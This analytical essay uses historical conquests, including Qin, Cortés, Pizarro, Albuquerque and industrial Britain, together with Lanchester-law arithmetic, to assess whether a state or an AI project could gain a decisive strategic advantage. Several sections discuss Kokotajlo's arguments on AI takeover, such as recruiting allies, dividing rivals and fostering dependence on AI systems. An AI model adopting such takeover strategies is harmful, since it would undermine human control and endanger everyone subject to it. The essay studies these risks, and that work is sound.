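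The few successful alliances suggest that the outcome was not inevitable. Zhao, Wei and Chu together saved Zhao's capital from a Qin siege in 257 BC. In 247 another alliance drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. According to Hui, this was the only anti-Qin alliance with a single commander, a general from Wei. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui judges that Qin, which held about half of all the territory by 257, was already stronger than the other six states combined, but cites its defeat in 247 as a warning against relying on such calculations.

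### What division is worth

Under the square law, a conqueror outnumbered *N* to 1 needs a quality advantage of *N*² if its enemies fight together. If they fight in *n* separate battles of equal size, each battle uses up (*N*/*n*)² of the conqueror's strength, for a total of *N*²/*n*.

| Odds against the conqueror | Quality needed against all at once | In three separate fights | In six separate fights |
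|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 to 1 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 1 | 16 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 6 to 1 | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 to 1 | 81 | 27 | 13.5 |

The calculation assumes that neither side replaces its losses between fights and that nobody intervenes in a fight between two others.

In a hypothetical war, a conqueror has 100 units of quality 2, and six kingdoms have 50 units of quality 1 each. If the conqueror fights the kingdoms one at a time, it beats all six and has 50 units left. If it fights all six at once, they destroy it and lose only 35 of their 300 units. Three lasting pairs would also be enough to stop the conqueror, because it would use up its whole army on the first two pairs and the third would survive.

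These gains depend on the square law. Under the linear law, three small armies wear the conqueror down as much as one army of their combined size, so a conqueror outnumbered 3 to 1 needs a quality of 3 whether it fights them together or separately. Under a law halfway between the two, the required quality falls from 5.2 against everyone at once to 3 with three separate fights and 2.1 with six. Since real battles fit neither the square law nor the linear law well, the benefit of dividing an enemy is probably real but smaller than the table implies.

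A kingdom equal in size to each of its six rivals would face odds of 6 to 1 and need a quality of 6 even if it fought them in turn. Qin's army was surely not six times as good as the others. But that requirement assumes that losses are not replaced, and Qin had years between wars to raise new armies, with more land and people after each conquest. It also killed captured and defeated soldiers in such numbers that the losers could not rebuild. If a conqueror fully replaces its losses after each fight and the defeated never do, it needs a quality of only (*N*/*n*)², which is 1 at odds of 6 to 1 with six fights.

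This method took Qin 135 years, from its first reforms to final victory. A state whose technological lead lasted five years could not copy it. That state would have to break up its opponents' coalition much faster or start from a stronger position.

### The final conquests and the fall of the dynasty

From 236 BC Qin stopped taking territory piece by piece and set out to destroy the other kingdoms. Its strategist Li Si argued that they were now very weak and that delay would only give them time to form another alliance. Qin planned to keep distant states quiet while it attacked nearby ones, and it paid more bribes to prevent last-minute cooperation.

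Han, the smallest, fell in 230 BC. Zhao fell in 228. Qin had again bribed a minister, this time to turn the king against Li Mu, a general who had repeatedly beaten Qin's armies. The king had Li Mu killed, and the capital fell within months. Wei fell in 225, when Qin's engineers diverted river water into its capital. Chu destroyed a first invading army of 200,000 men, but Qin returned with 600,000 and conquered Chu in 223. Qi, the only other kingdom still intact, did not exploit Qin's defeat in Chu. Yan fell in 222, and Qi surrendered the next year.

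Qin turned the conquered kingdoms into prefectures and counties, which was easier because they already had tax registers and officials that Qin could take over. Its king, now the First Emperor, then tried to expand on several frontiers at once. Taxes, forced labour and military service grew so heavy that, in Hui's account, obedience could be as deadly as revolt. Rebellions spread across the empire after the emperor's death, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, 15 years after unification.

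The empire lasted much longer than the Qin dynasty. The Han dynasty soon reunited the country, using Qin's administrative system. A harsh conqueror may therefore lose power quickly and still end the independence of the states it defeated.

### Balance-of-power theory

Many scholars of international relations would have predicted that Qin would fail. According to balance-of-power theory, no state comes to dominate a system of independent states, because the others ally, arm or copy its methods to stop it. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern advocate, thought this would happen wherever states wanted to survive and had no government above them. He cited China's Warring States period as an example of such competition, although it ended with Qin conquering the other states.

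A second obstacle to conquest is that it becomes harder as a state expands. Armies weaken as they move away from home, and each new province needs a garrison. Hui thinks both obstacles are real, but that a would-be conqueror can overcome them with reforms, divide-and-conquer diplomacy and brutality.

Early modern Europe is Hui's contrasting case. From 1495 its leading powers, France and the Habsburgs, hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices instead of building up their own administrations. They could win battles but could seldom afford to finish a war. Revolutionary France introduced conscription, direct rule and promotion by merit, much as Qin had, and Napoleon nearly conquered the continent. But he depended on allies whom Britain could pay to desert him. France's innovations also alarmed the other powers at once, whereas Qin looked for decades like one more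 kingdom trying to recover its position.

A state with a sudden lead in AI would resemble France more than Qin on this point. Its rivals would probably see the danger earlier than Qin's did, even if they could do less about it.

Hui argues against attributing the difference to Europe's mountains and seas or to China's shared culture, since China also had large rivers and mountain ranges, and Europe also had a common civilisation. With only two systems to compare, it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

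A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a book from the same project, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), examine whether the theory holds outside modern Europe, where scholars first developed it. The book has eight case studies, covering Assyria, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Warring States, the Americas and East Asia. Each examines whether power stayed divided among two or more leading states, and whether the others tried to balance against a state that pulled ahead. The second question allowed for cases where the theory correctly predicted that states would try to balance but wrongly predicted that they would succeed.

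Balance-of-power theory predicted outcomes poorly. Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome in their cases was "over and over again" hegemony, meaning that one state controlled the foreign policy of others. They conclude that evidence from outside Europe contradicts much conventional wisdom about the balance of power. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review article, also finds mounting evidence against the theory, though it allows that a weaker version might be saved.

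The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because hegemony in this sense is milder than conquest and covered only a region. Rome never controlled some of its neighbours, including the Parthian empire. Outside powers could also restore a balance, as Russia and the United States did when they entered modern Europe's wars. A state seeking to dominate the whole planet would have to defeat these powers too, but if it succeeded, no outside power would be left to restore the balance.

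### Why states leave the fighting to others

Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, including those that don't help, so each has a reason to free-ride by letting the others fight. Against the conqueror with 100 units of quality 2, one or two of the six kingdoms would lose everything. Three can win, but they lose two thirds of their forces. The loss falls to 29% with four, 18% with five and 12% with all six.

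A kingdom can stay home, keep its whole army and still be safe if the other five are already fighting. If only one is fighting, a second that joins it will be destroyed too. A kingdom's help decides the outcome only when exactly two others are already fighting, and it can rarely be sure of that. Much of the problem is trust, since each kingdom would lose little by fighting if it could rely on all the others to fight too.

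Kaufman and colleagues add that distant states feel less threatened and expect the conqueror's neighbours to bear the burden of stopping it. Some states join the stronger side for a share of the spoils. Governments may not know which rival is the real danger, and copying the leading state's reforms often means attacking powerful people at home. Despair also weakens coalitions. Han Fei, a philosopher who lived through Qin's rise, warned that states that kept rescuing doomed neighbours only wore out their own armies.

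A larger advantage makes cooperation even harder. If the conqueror's quality rises from 2 to 5, five of the six kingdoms must fight together to win. At 7, all six must, so the conqueror needs to bribe only one of them. At 9 or above, even all six together lose, and resisting makes sense only to increase the conqueror's losses.

Brooks and Wohlforth make a similar claim about the real world in *World Out of Balance* (2008). They argue that once one state's share of power passes a certain threshold, outside constraints on its security policy largely stop working, and that the United States has passed it. Their article *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) gives some of the reasons. One government commands American power, while its challengers would have to coordinate several armies. China or Russia cannot arm against the United States without frightening its own neighbours, who may then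 arm against it. They also write that coalitions have sometimes stopped a hegemon from emerging but have never toppled an established one.

That last claim is too strong for ancient history. The Babylonians and the Medes together destroyed the Assyrian empire in the late seventh century BC, and the rebels who brought down Qin revived the old kingdoms. Both empires, though, had been weakening from within.

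Scholars disagree about whether the United States still escapes balancing by other states. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) concede that it has become less dominant, but they place it safely above China and find the world still largely free of balancing. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply published by the Cato Institute, calls American dominance a thing of the past. *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* argues that a focus on military alliances overlooks quieter ways states loosen a hegemon's hold on them. In a journal issue on the 2008 book (introduced by Simms, 2011), Erik Voeten points out that overwhelming American power also frees other countries from having to follow Washington for protection against a rival superpower.

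The American example is weak evidence about world conquest. Several of the strongest states are American allies and benefit from the alliance. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves note that the powers that provoked coalitions in the past were good at seizing territory and were close to their victims. Countries that tolerate a distant hegemon might not tolerate one that had begun to annex its neighbours.

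### The stopping power of water

The political scientist John Mearsheimer accepts that great powers seek as much dominance as they can get, but thinks the oceans limit them to their own region. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he argues that armies win and hold territory, and that an army is weakest when it has to land on a coast that another great power defends. It must arrive in ships, with limited supplies, against an enemy who can bring up reinforcements by land. A state might dominate its own continent, as the United States does, and still be unable to conquer another. It would also support a rival's neighbours to stop that rival from dominating a different continent. Jeffrey Legro, writing in the issue that Simms introduced, describes this "stopping power of water" as Mearsheimer's main barrier to American global hegemony.

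Qin never faced this barrier because it could march to all its rivals. A modern Qin that had conquered all of Asia would still be separated from the Americas by the Pacific, and its opponents there would have time to arm. Mearsheimer allowed for one exception, a state with clear nuclear superiority over everyone else.

Kaufman and colleagues doubt that water has such a constant effect. The straits and the Aegean Sea hindered Persia's attempts to conquer Greece, but Rome later used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route. Water's effect depends on the technology for crossing it and for defending the shore, and AI could improve both. Long-range drones and missiles might disarm a country without a landing, but an occupier would still have to ship in soldiers or robots and keep them supplied.

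Distance also makes a powerful state look less threatening. Brooks and Wohlforth count America's position between two oceans among the reasons other states have not combined against it. An ocean that protects a coalition's members can therefore also make them slower to unite. An invader that finds allies on the far shore, as the Spanish did in Mexico, needs to bring far fewer soldiers of its own.

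## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests: small forces with better weapons

In the early sixteenth century, a few thousand Spanish and Portuguese soldiers overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas and seized several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offered these campaigns as counterexamples to the rule that a conqueror must have more resources than everyone else combined. He was asking whether an AI system that started with few resources could take over the world, but the argument applies more easily to a state, which starts with many. He based the essay on Wikipedia articles, and historians would correct it in several places.

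### Cortés in Mexico

On 22 April 1519 Hernán Cortés anchored off the Gulf coast of Mexico with eleven ships, 450 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, by the count in Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. The Aztec empire lay inland. It drew tribute from several million people and had its capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake.

Cortés soon found allies, first among the Totonacs of the coast, who paid tribute to the Aztecs. Tlaxcala had never belonged to the Aztec empire, though Kokotajlo's outline describes it as a city thinking of rebelling. Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) explains that it had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés in September 1519 and then joined him, and their rulers offered him their daughters in marriage to seal the alliance. Much of the bargaining went through Malintzin, a woman the Maya had given to the Spaniards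 as a slave. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* notes her skill at making allies out of enemies.

In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. The following spring the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers and enlisted the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses.

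The Tlaxcalans could have finished off the Spaniards, but took them in. Over the next ten months Cortés won over or subdued the cities around the lake, and his shipbuilder assembled 13 small warships to control the water. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor. The final siege lasted from May to August 1521. Kokotajlo estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that took the city.

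*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by Matthew Restall, attacks as a myth the older story that 500 Spaniards toppled an empire, as Oxford University Press notes. That story came mostly from people with something to gain. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo calls the standard accounts "just Spanish men aggrandizing their own story." Conquistadors also wrote *probanzas*, formal reports of their services, in which they deliberately understated the native forces, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*. The Tlaxcalans responded with their own *probanza*, in which they claimed to have saved Cortés during the siege. They too had reasons to exaggerate, but historians now largely accept that their role was decisive. Stefan Rinke's recent history, reviewed in Library Journal's *Conquistadors and Aztecs*, concludes that Cortés could not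 have stormed the capital without hundreds of thousands of indigenous allies.

### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 167, when he entered the Inca empire in 1532, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca and arrived with a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed a great many and captured the emperor. The economic historian Philip Hoffman notes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Pizarro had no native allies at that point. Pizarro extorted a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, then executed Atahualpa in 1533.

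Pizarro took the Inca capital, Cuzco, with the help of local factions and governed through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but his army of over 100,000 could not dislodge the 190 Spaniards in Cuzco in a year-long siege. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

Taken at face value, the odds at Cuzco were 526 to 1, so each Spaniard would have needed 526 times the quality of an Inca soldier under the linear law and about 277,000 times under the square law. No sixteenth-century weapon gave that large an advantage. Neither law fits a siege, because only a small part of the besieging army can reach the defenders at once. The count of 190 Spaniards also excludes the Andean peoples who fought beside them. At Cajamarca, the Incas had walked into the ambush unarmed. These battles are better evidence for the value of surprise,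 strong positions and local help than for any particular ratio of quality.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

The Portuguese first reached India by sea in 1498. According to Kokotajlo, Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king devise a plan in 1506 to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, and usually had about a thousand European soldiers to carry it out. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and gained lasting control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Merchants had to sail with the monsoon, which made their traffic predictable, and much of it passed through a few straits. A modest fleet in the right harbours could therefore tax or block a lot of trade.

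Albuquerque's enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the Portuguese had better ships, armour and guns, though not dramatically better. Like the Spaniards, they relied on local allies. Albuquerque lost Goa within months of first taking it and had to conquer it again. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals, so Kokotajlo is too generous in considering the plan complete by that year.

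### A conqueror who recruits

Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about its target and quarrels within its own ranks. He thinks it needs only a moderate edge in technology, strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did.

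Kokotajlo guesses that they would have lacked experience of conquest. The Spaniards had already taken the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. In a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he adds that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his own expedition, while the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs.

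In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo generalized this into a model of military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror beats rivals one at a time, gains allies for the next fight with each victory, and becomes the ruler whom everyone expects everyone else to accept. Kokotajlo had first tried to express the Spanish advantage as a multiplier. From a list of their equipment, he would have guessed that they could beat ten times their number, but they defeated empires roughly 10,000 times larger. A participant suggested, and Kokotajlo agreed, that conquest might spread more like an epidemic, so that once the conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the amount conquered depends mainly on how much there is to conquer.

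Recruiting lowers the quality a would-be world conqueror's own forces need, because each recruit counts twice, as a loss to the enemy and a gain to the conqueror. Suppose a state has a share *s* of the world's strength and persuades a fraction *f* of the rest to fight for it. Under the linear law, its own forces need a quality of (1 − *s*)(1 − 2*f*)/*s*, and under the square law they need the square of that. If the same fraction stays neutral instead, 2*f* becomes *f*. The table gives the results for a state with a tenth of the world's strength.

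| Fraction of the rest | Linear law, if it stays neutral | Linear law, if it joins | Square law, if it stays neutral | Square law, if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 7.2 | 66 | 52 |
| 25% | 6.8 | 4.5 | 46 | 20 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 1.8 | 29 | 3.2 |

The state needs no advantage in quality if 44% of the rest of the world joins it. Something like this happened at Tenochtitlan, where the two coalitions were broadly similar in size. So the sceptics were roughly right about what the winning side needs, and Kokotajlo was right that the conqueror can be a very small part of that side.

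It is harder to explain why the smallest partner ended up in charge. The Spaniards were badly divided, and Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler played them off against one another. He credits Spanish cunning in part but thinks other factors mattered more. One was probably that only the Spaniards could call on ships, horses and men from across the ocean. Their allies also distrusted one another. The Spaniards at first left most local rulers and tribute systems in place, so submitting may have looked like exchanging one overlord for another. By the time the Spaniards broke their treaties, no rival coalition was strong enough to punish them.

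### Disease

The most serious objection to Kokotajlo's essay came from Matthew Barnett and other readers, who argued that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, were the main reason the conquests succeeded. By some estimates, disease eventually killed 90% or more of the native population. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

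Kokotajlo replied that losing even 90% of the population would only reduce odds of 10,000 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, which is still an astonishing gap. Barnett answered that power falls faster than population. When nine people in ten die, the chain of command collapses, nobody tends the crops, many survivors are disabled, and hardly any state is left. On that view, an empire that lost 90% of its people could lose 99.9% of its power.

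Barnett is probably right about the effect of such a loss, but the empires fell before it happened. The decline took decades and several epidemics, and Kokotajlo put the toll of the first wave nearer to half. Hoffman cites a demographic analysis which found that the population would have recovered if it had faced only the diseases, but war, flight and forced labour prevented that by breaking up families. Hoffman also doubts that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, although some epidemic killed their ruler and helped start the civil war.

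Kokotajlo stresses that in Mexico, Cortés had already won over Tlaxcala and seized Moctezuma before anyone caught smallpox. The disease also killed his allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold out through a three-month siege. But the epidemic arrived just after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out, and it left the Aztecs with a new and inexperienced ruler. When allied leaders died of it, Cortés could also replace them with men loyal to him.

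After reading further, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%. He had added a caveat to his essay that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading what he called "three giant history books". One of them was William Prescott's nineteenth-century narrative, which relies on Spanish accounts that historians now distrust. A recent review essay is titled *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. Some historians doubt, for example, that Cortés ever controlled Mexico through a captive Moctezuma, a claim Kokotajlo uses to argue that Cortés was winning before the epidemic.

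Disease cannot explain the Portuguese conquests, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had the same immunity as the Portuguese. It also does not explain why Europeans reached the Americas first, because, as Hoffman notes, Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have carried the same infections.

### How far behind were the Aztecs and Incas?

Kokotajlo calls the Spanish edge moderate because the Spaniards had nothing like a machine gun. Their handguns took two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords. The military historian Bret Devereaux disagrees. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), he writes that armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind Old World armies in military technology, though often not in other fields. Steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined close formations would each probably have been enough to overwhelm them. A Roman legion or a Han Chinese army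 would have had many of the same advantages fifteen centuries earlier, if it could have crossed the ocean.

The details support a large gap in military technology, though the Spanish were not invulnerable. The Aztecs' obsidian-edged swords cut as well as steel but broke against it and did little damage to mail. But many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the Spanish forces came close to destruction several times. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the Spanish technologies, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He put ships last, but thought they arguably deserved a higher place because of the lake warships in Mexico. Cannon were most useful for knocking down fortifications.

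Horses did so much damage partly because nobody in the Americas knew how to fight them. The Aztecs had excellent scouts and tracked Cortés from the moment he arrived, but they had to learn about cavalry, cannon and night attacks by losing battles. They never mastered the long pike, which Kokotajlo considers the best answer they could have found. Camilla Townsend, whose book *Fifth Sun* draws on sources in the Aztecs' own language, reports in Page 99 Test (2019) that the early texts contain no evidence for the claim, common in popular histories, that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. The Aztecs understood at the time that their problem was technological.

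In comments on the essay, Kokotajlo accepted that the edge was huge, judged by its results. But he argued that an observer comparing the two armies on paper would have badly underestimated it, and that people might make the same mistake about drones or missiles designed by AI. This warning is reasonable, but it weakens his claim that a moderate edge is enough. If Devereaux is right, the edge in Mexico and Peru was enormous, and only the Portuguese case shows what a moderate one can do.

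### Ports, provinces and failed expeditions

A moderate technological lead won the Portuguese a string of harbours. Barnett objected that taking trading ports falls far short of conquering civilisations. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more soldiers than Albuquerque, so the case still shows that army size can be a poor guide to who will win. A reader of *Predictions questions about conquistadors* took the objection further, noting that Portugal remained a minor power in India and achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China. This objection seems decisive for world conquest, because Portugal gained income and leverage from controlling the sea lanes, but the large Asian states kept their armies, land and independence.

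A moderate advantage in weapons could achieve more with a traitor's help. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the nawab of Bengal. Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle. The Company lost about two dozen men and gained control of one of the richest provinces in Asia. It then took most of another century to subdue the rest of India.

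Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked famous successes. When he started, he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro. He predicted that a similar case would exist nearby, and found Albuquerque after 20 minutes of searching. But anyone who searches for great conquerors will find people who won. Juan Ponce de León died after Floridians attacked his colony in 1521, and Kokotajlo mentions perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas and starved. His rough guess was one or two failures of similar scale for each success, which would still be a remarkable record.

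The Maya, the most instructive exception, faced the same horses, steel and diseases, yet their last independent kingdom survived until 1697. They had no single emperor whom the Spaniards could seize and no central administration to take over. Division among the six kingdoms had helped Qin in China, but in the Americas the most vulnerable societies were large empires in which millions obeyed one man and many of them resented it.

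### Would alert, connected states fall the same way?

Kokotajlo himself thinks the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés, and much larger invasions after him, if they had been able to watch Spain and its Caribbean colonies unseen for twenty years. In that case, he thinks, the conquest would have taken centuries if it happened at all. Modern governments are closer to those imaginary Aztecs than to the real ones. They watch one another with satellites and spies, and they buy or copy each other's weapons. They would also hear of a neighbour's fall within minutes, whereas the Incas had heard nothing of Tenochtitlan eleven years after it fell.

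The conquistadors' small numbers also protected them. Moctezuma could let a few hundred strangers into his capital because they seemed manageable, and Atahualpa also underestimated a small Spanish force. No rival would let a great power's army into its capital this way, but that power might persuade other countries to depend on its AI systems for their communications, finance or defence.

If one state's lead in AI grew very quickly, its rivals could know about its new weapons without knowing how to fight them, as happened to the Aztecs with Spanish cavalry. If new weapons and tactics arrived every few months, defenders might always be learning to counter the previous generation. Whether they adapted in time would then depend more on how quickly they could build equipment and train troops than on how well informed they were.

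Of the conditions that helped the conquerors, local grievances have changed least. Many countries fear a neighbour more than a distant great power, and a state with a large lead in AI could offer them weapons, money or revenge. The Tlaxcalans, surrounded by a hostile empire, had sound reasons to ally with the Spanish in 1519. Governments today know how that alliance ended, but a government facing immediate defeat by its neighbour might still accept a similar offer.

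## Britain's industrial lead: how far ahead is far enough

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its navy could carry troops to almost any coast. Around 1860 it produced roughly half of the world's coal and iron. Its empire became the largest in history, covering nearly a quarter of the world's land. Yet Britain never came close to ruling France, Germany, Russia or the United States.

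### China and Sudan

The First Opium War began after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium in 1839. Britain sent about 4,000 soldiers in 1840, and by 1842 it had about 12,000 in China, more than half of them Indian, along with some 7,000 sailors. China's Qing dynasty had around 800,000 soldiers on paper, but they were scattered across the empire and carried matchlocks, bows and spears. The *Nemesis*, a British iron steamer, needed less than two metres of water, so it could attack forts and junks far up rivers that sailing warships could not enter. In one day near Canton in January 1841, British forces killed nearly 300 Chinese soldiers and lost none. In July 1842 they blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and the court soon agreed to peace.

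In the First Opium War, Britain had 69 men killed in battle and 451 wounded, though disease killed many more. Estimates of Chinese killed and wounded run from about 7,000 to 20,000, or roughly 14 to 38 for each British battle casualty. Britain gained Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars, while the Qing kept the rest of China. British and French troops took Beijing in 1860 but still left the dynasty in power.

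The gap was even wider at Omdurman in Sudan, in September 1898. Herbert Kitchener commanded 8,200 British soldiers and 17,600 Egyptians and Sudanese, with artillery and Maxim machine guns. About 52,000 followers of the Mahdist state attacked them in daylight across open ground. Kitchener had 48 men killed and 382 wounded, while the Mahdists had about 12,000 killed and 13,000 wounded.

Those losses imply that each of Kitchener's soldiers had 58 times the quality of a Mahdist under the linear law, and about 90 times under the square law. Both figures are far above the 9 to 1 that RAND's researchers suspect is the limit against a sophisticated opponent. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced 8 to 9% of world output between 1870 and 1913. To beat the rest of the world combined, its forces would have needed about 10 times their opponents' quality under the linear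 law and 100 to 125 times under the square law. If the whole world had fought as the Mahdists did, Britain would have had more than enough quality under the linear law and nearly enough under the square law.

But many of Britain's opponents could buy modern weapons. In 1896 an Ethiopian army with rifles from several European countries, including Italy, routed an Italian force of about 17,000 at Adwa. A year after Omdurman, Britain went to war with the Boer republics of southern Africa, whose farmers had German rifles and French artillery. Britain and its colonies needed about 450,000 men and more than two and a half years to defeat fewer than 90,000 Boers. About 22,000 of the empire's soldiers died, most from disease.

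### The other industrial powers

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output. The last column below is calculated as if Britain's share of the world's military resources equaled its share of manufacturing output.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | France | Quality Britain needed, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 91 |
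| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 7.9% | 16 |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 11 |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 19 |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% | 6.1% | 40 |

Britain's best chance on this measure came around 1880, when it would have needed weapons 11 times as good as everyone else's. It had no such advantage over the other great powers. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, the *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain had to catch up. Britain also spent its money on ships and kept a small volunteer army. In 1880 its armed forces had about 370,000 men, compared with 430,000 in Germany, 540,000 in France and 790,000 in Russia.

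By Bairoch's figures, France and the United States manufactured about as much per person in 1860 as Britain had in the 1810s, and Germany about as much as Britain had in 1800. Britain was therefore four to six decades ahead of its main rivals in industry. But the rivals could still concentrate their smaller industries on arms, and they could make good rifles without matching Britain in cotton spinning.

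### Exporting the lead

Britain tried to keep its technology at home by law, but this did not work for long. A law of 1718 banned recruiting skilled craftsmen for work abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. By 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had a copy running near Düsseldorf, also named Cromford. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorized the designs, sailed for America in 1789, and had a mill working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 and dropped the last controls on machinery in 1843. After that, British manufacturers openly exported the machines that had given Britain its lead, because foreign customers paid well.

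Japan shows how quickly a determined buyer could catch up in weapons. When American warships forced their way into Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan had no steam navy. From 1868 a new government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad, conscripted an army and bought ships. In May 1905 a Japanese fleet destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima, losing three torpedo boats and about 117 men. British yards had built all four Japanese battleships. Japan had caught up with a European great power at sea in 52 years, though it still made less than 3% of the world's manufactures.

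In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Expensive weapons spread quickly among rich states if they fit existing habits, but slowly if they require new training, careers and doctrine, which makes the pioneer's advantage last longer. With aircraft carriers, one of Horowitz's cases, buying the ship was much easier than learning to fight with it.

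Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons are harder to copy now than when Britain led the world in industry. Before 1914, Germany could match a new British battleship within a few years. Stolen plans are far less useful today because modern weapons have so many interacting parts and depend on so much unwritten experience. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about 12 years after the American F-22, despite extensive cyber-espionage, and its designers struggled for years to build suitable engines. If Gilli and Gilli are right, a state that leads in military hardware today could keep its lead longer than Britain did.

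### Would thirty years have been enough?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this period to argue that a state or AI project could pull far enough ahead to gain such an advantage even without a sudden jump in technology. He had heard Christiano predict that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people who doubted that anyone could gain a decisive advantage saw such gradual progress as support for their view.

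Kokotajlo disagreed. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 400-point Elo advantage over the entire world of about 1910, which in chess means winning about 90% of the time. Thirty years of progress would take 3 years at 10 times the speed, and a little under four months at 100 times. He put the chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world in this way at 30% or more.

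Germany in 1939 could plausibly have defeated the world of 1913, but this is far from certain. Its output was about a seventh of world output in 1913, so it would have faced odds of 7 to 1. To match them, each German unit would have needed to be 7 times as effective as an enemy unit under Lanchester's linear law, or about 50 times under his square law. German bombers could have attacked armies that had almost no means of shooting them down. But German ground forces would have faced machine guns and quick-firing artillery, which the Mahdists at Omdurman did not have, and Germany would have needed oil from the rest of the world.

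Kokotajlo's naval evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that each new type of warship could defeat the entire fleet of the previous type, and lists HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906 among the examples. The *Dreadnought* could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while most earlier battleships could fire four. This gave it a great advantage over one older ship but only a small advantage against forty. Thirty years of naval progress produced a much larger gap than one new class of ship did.

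Britain is the hardest test of Kokotajlo's argument because it led its main rivals by more than 30 years in industrial output per head and could not have conquered them. But the argument requires a 30-year lead in weapons, which no great power of the industrial age had over all the others.

### Hoarded and public innovations

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the objection that everyone else combined would innovate faster. In the model, each project produces innovations at its own rate and either hoards or publishes them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the largest private hoard is ahead, even if the others together produce far more, and its advantage over the second-best project keeps growing.

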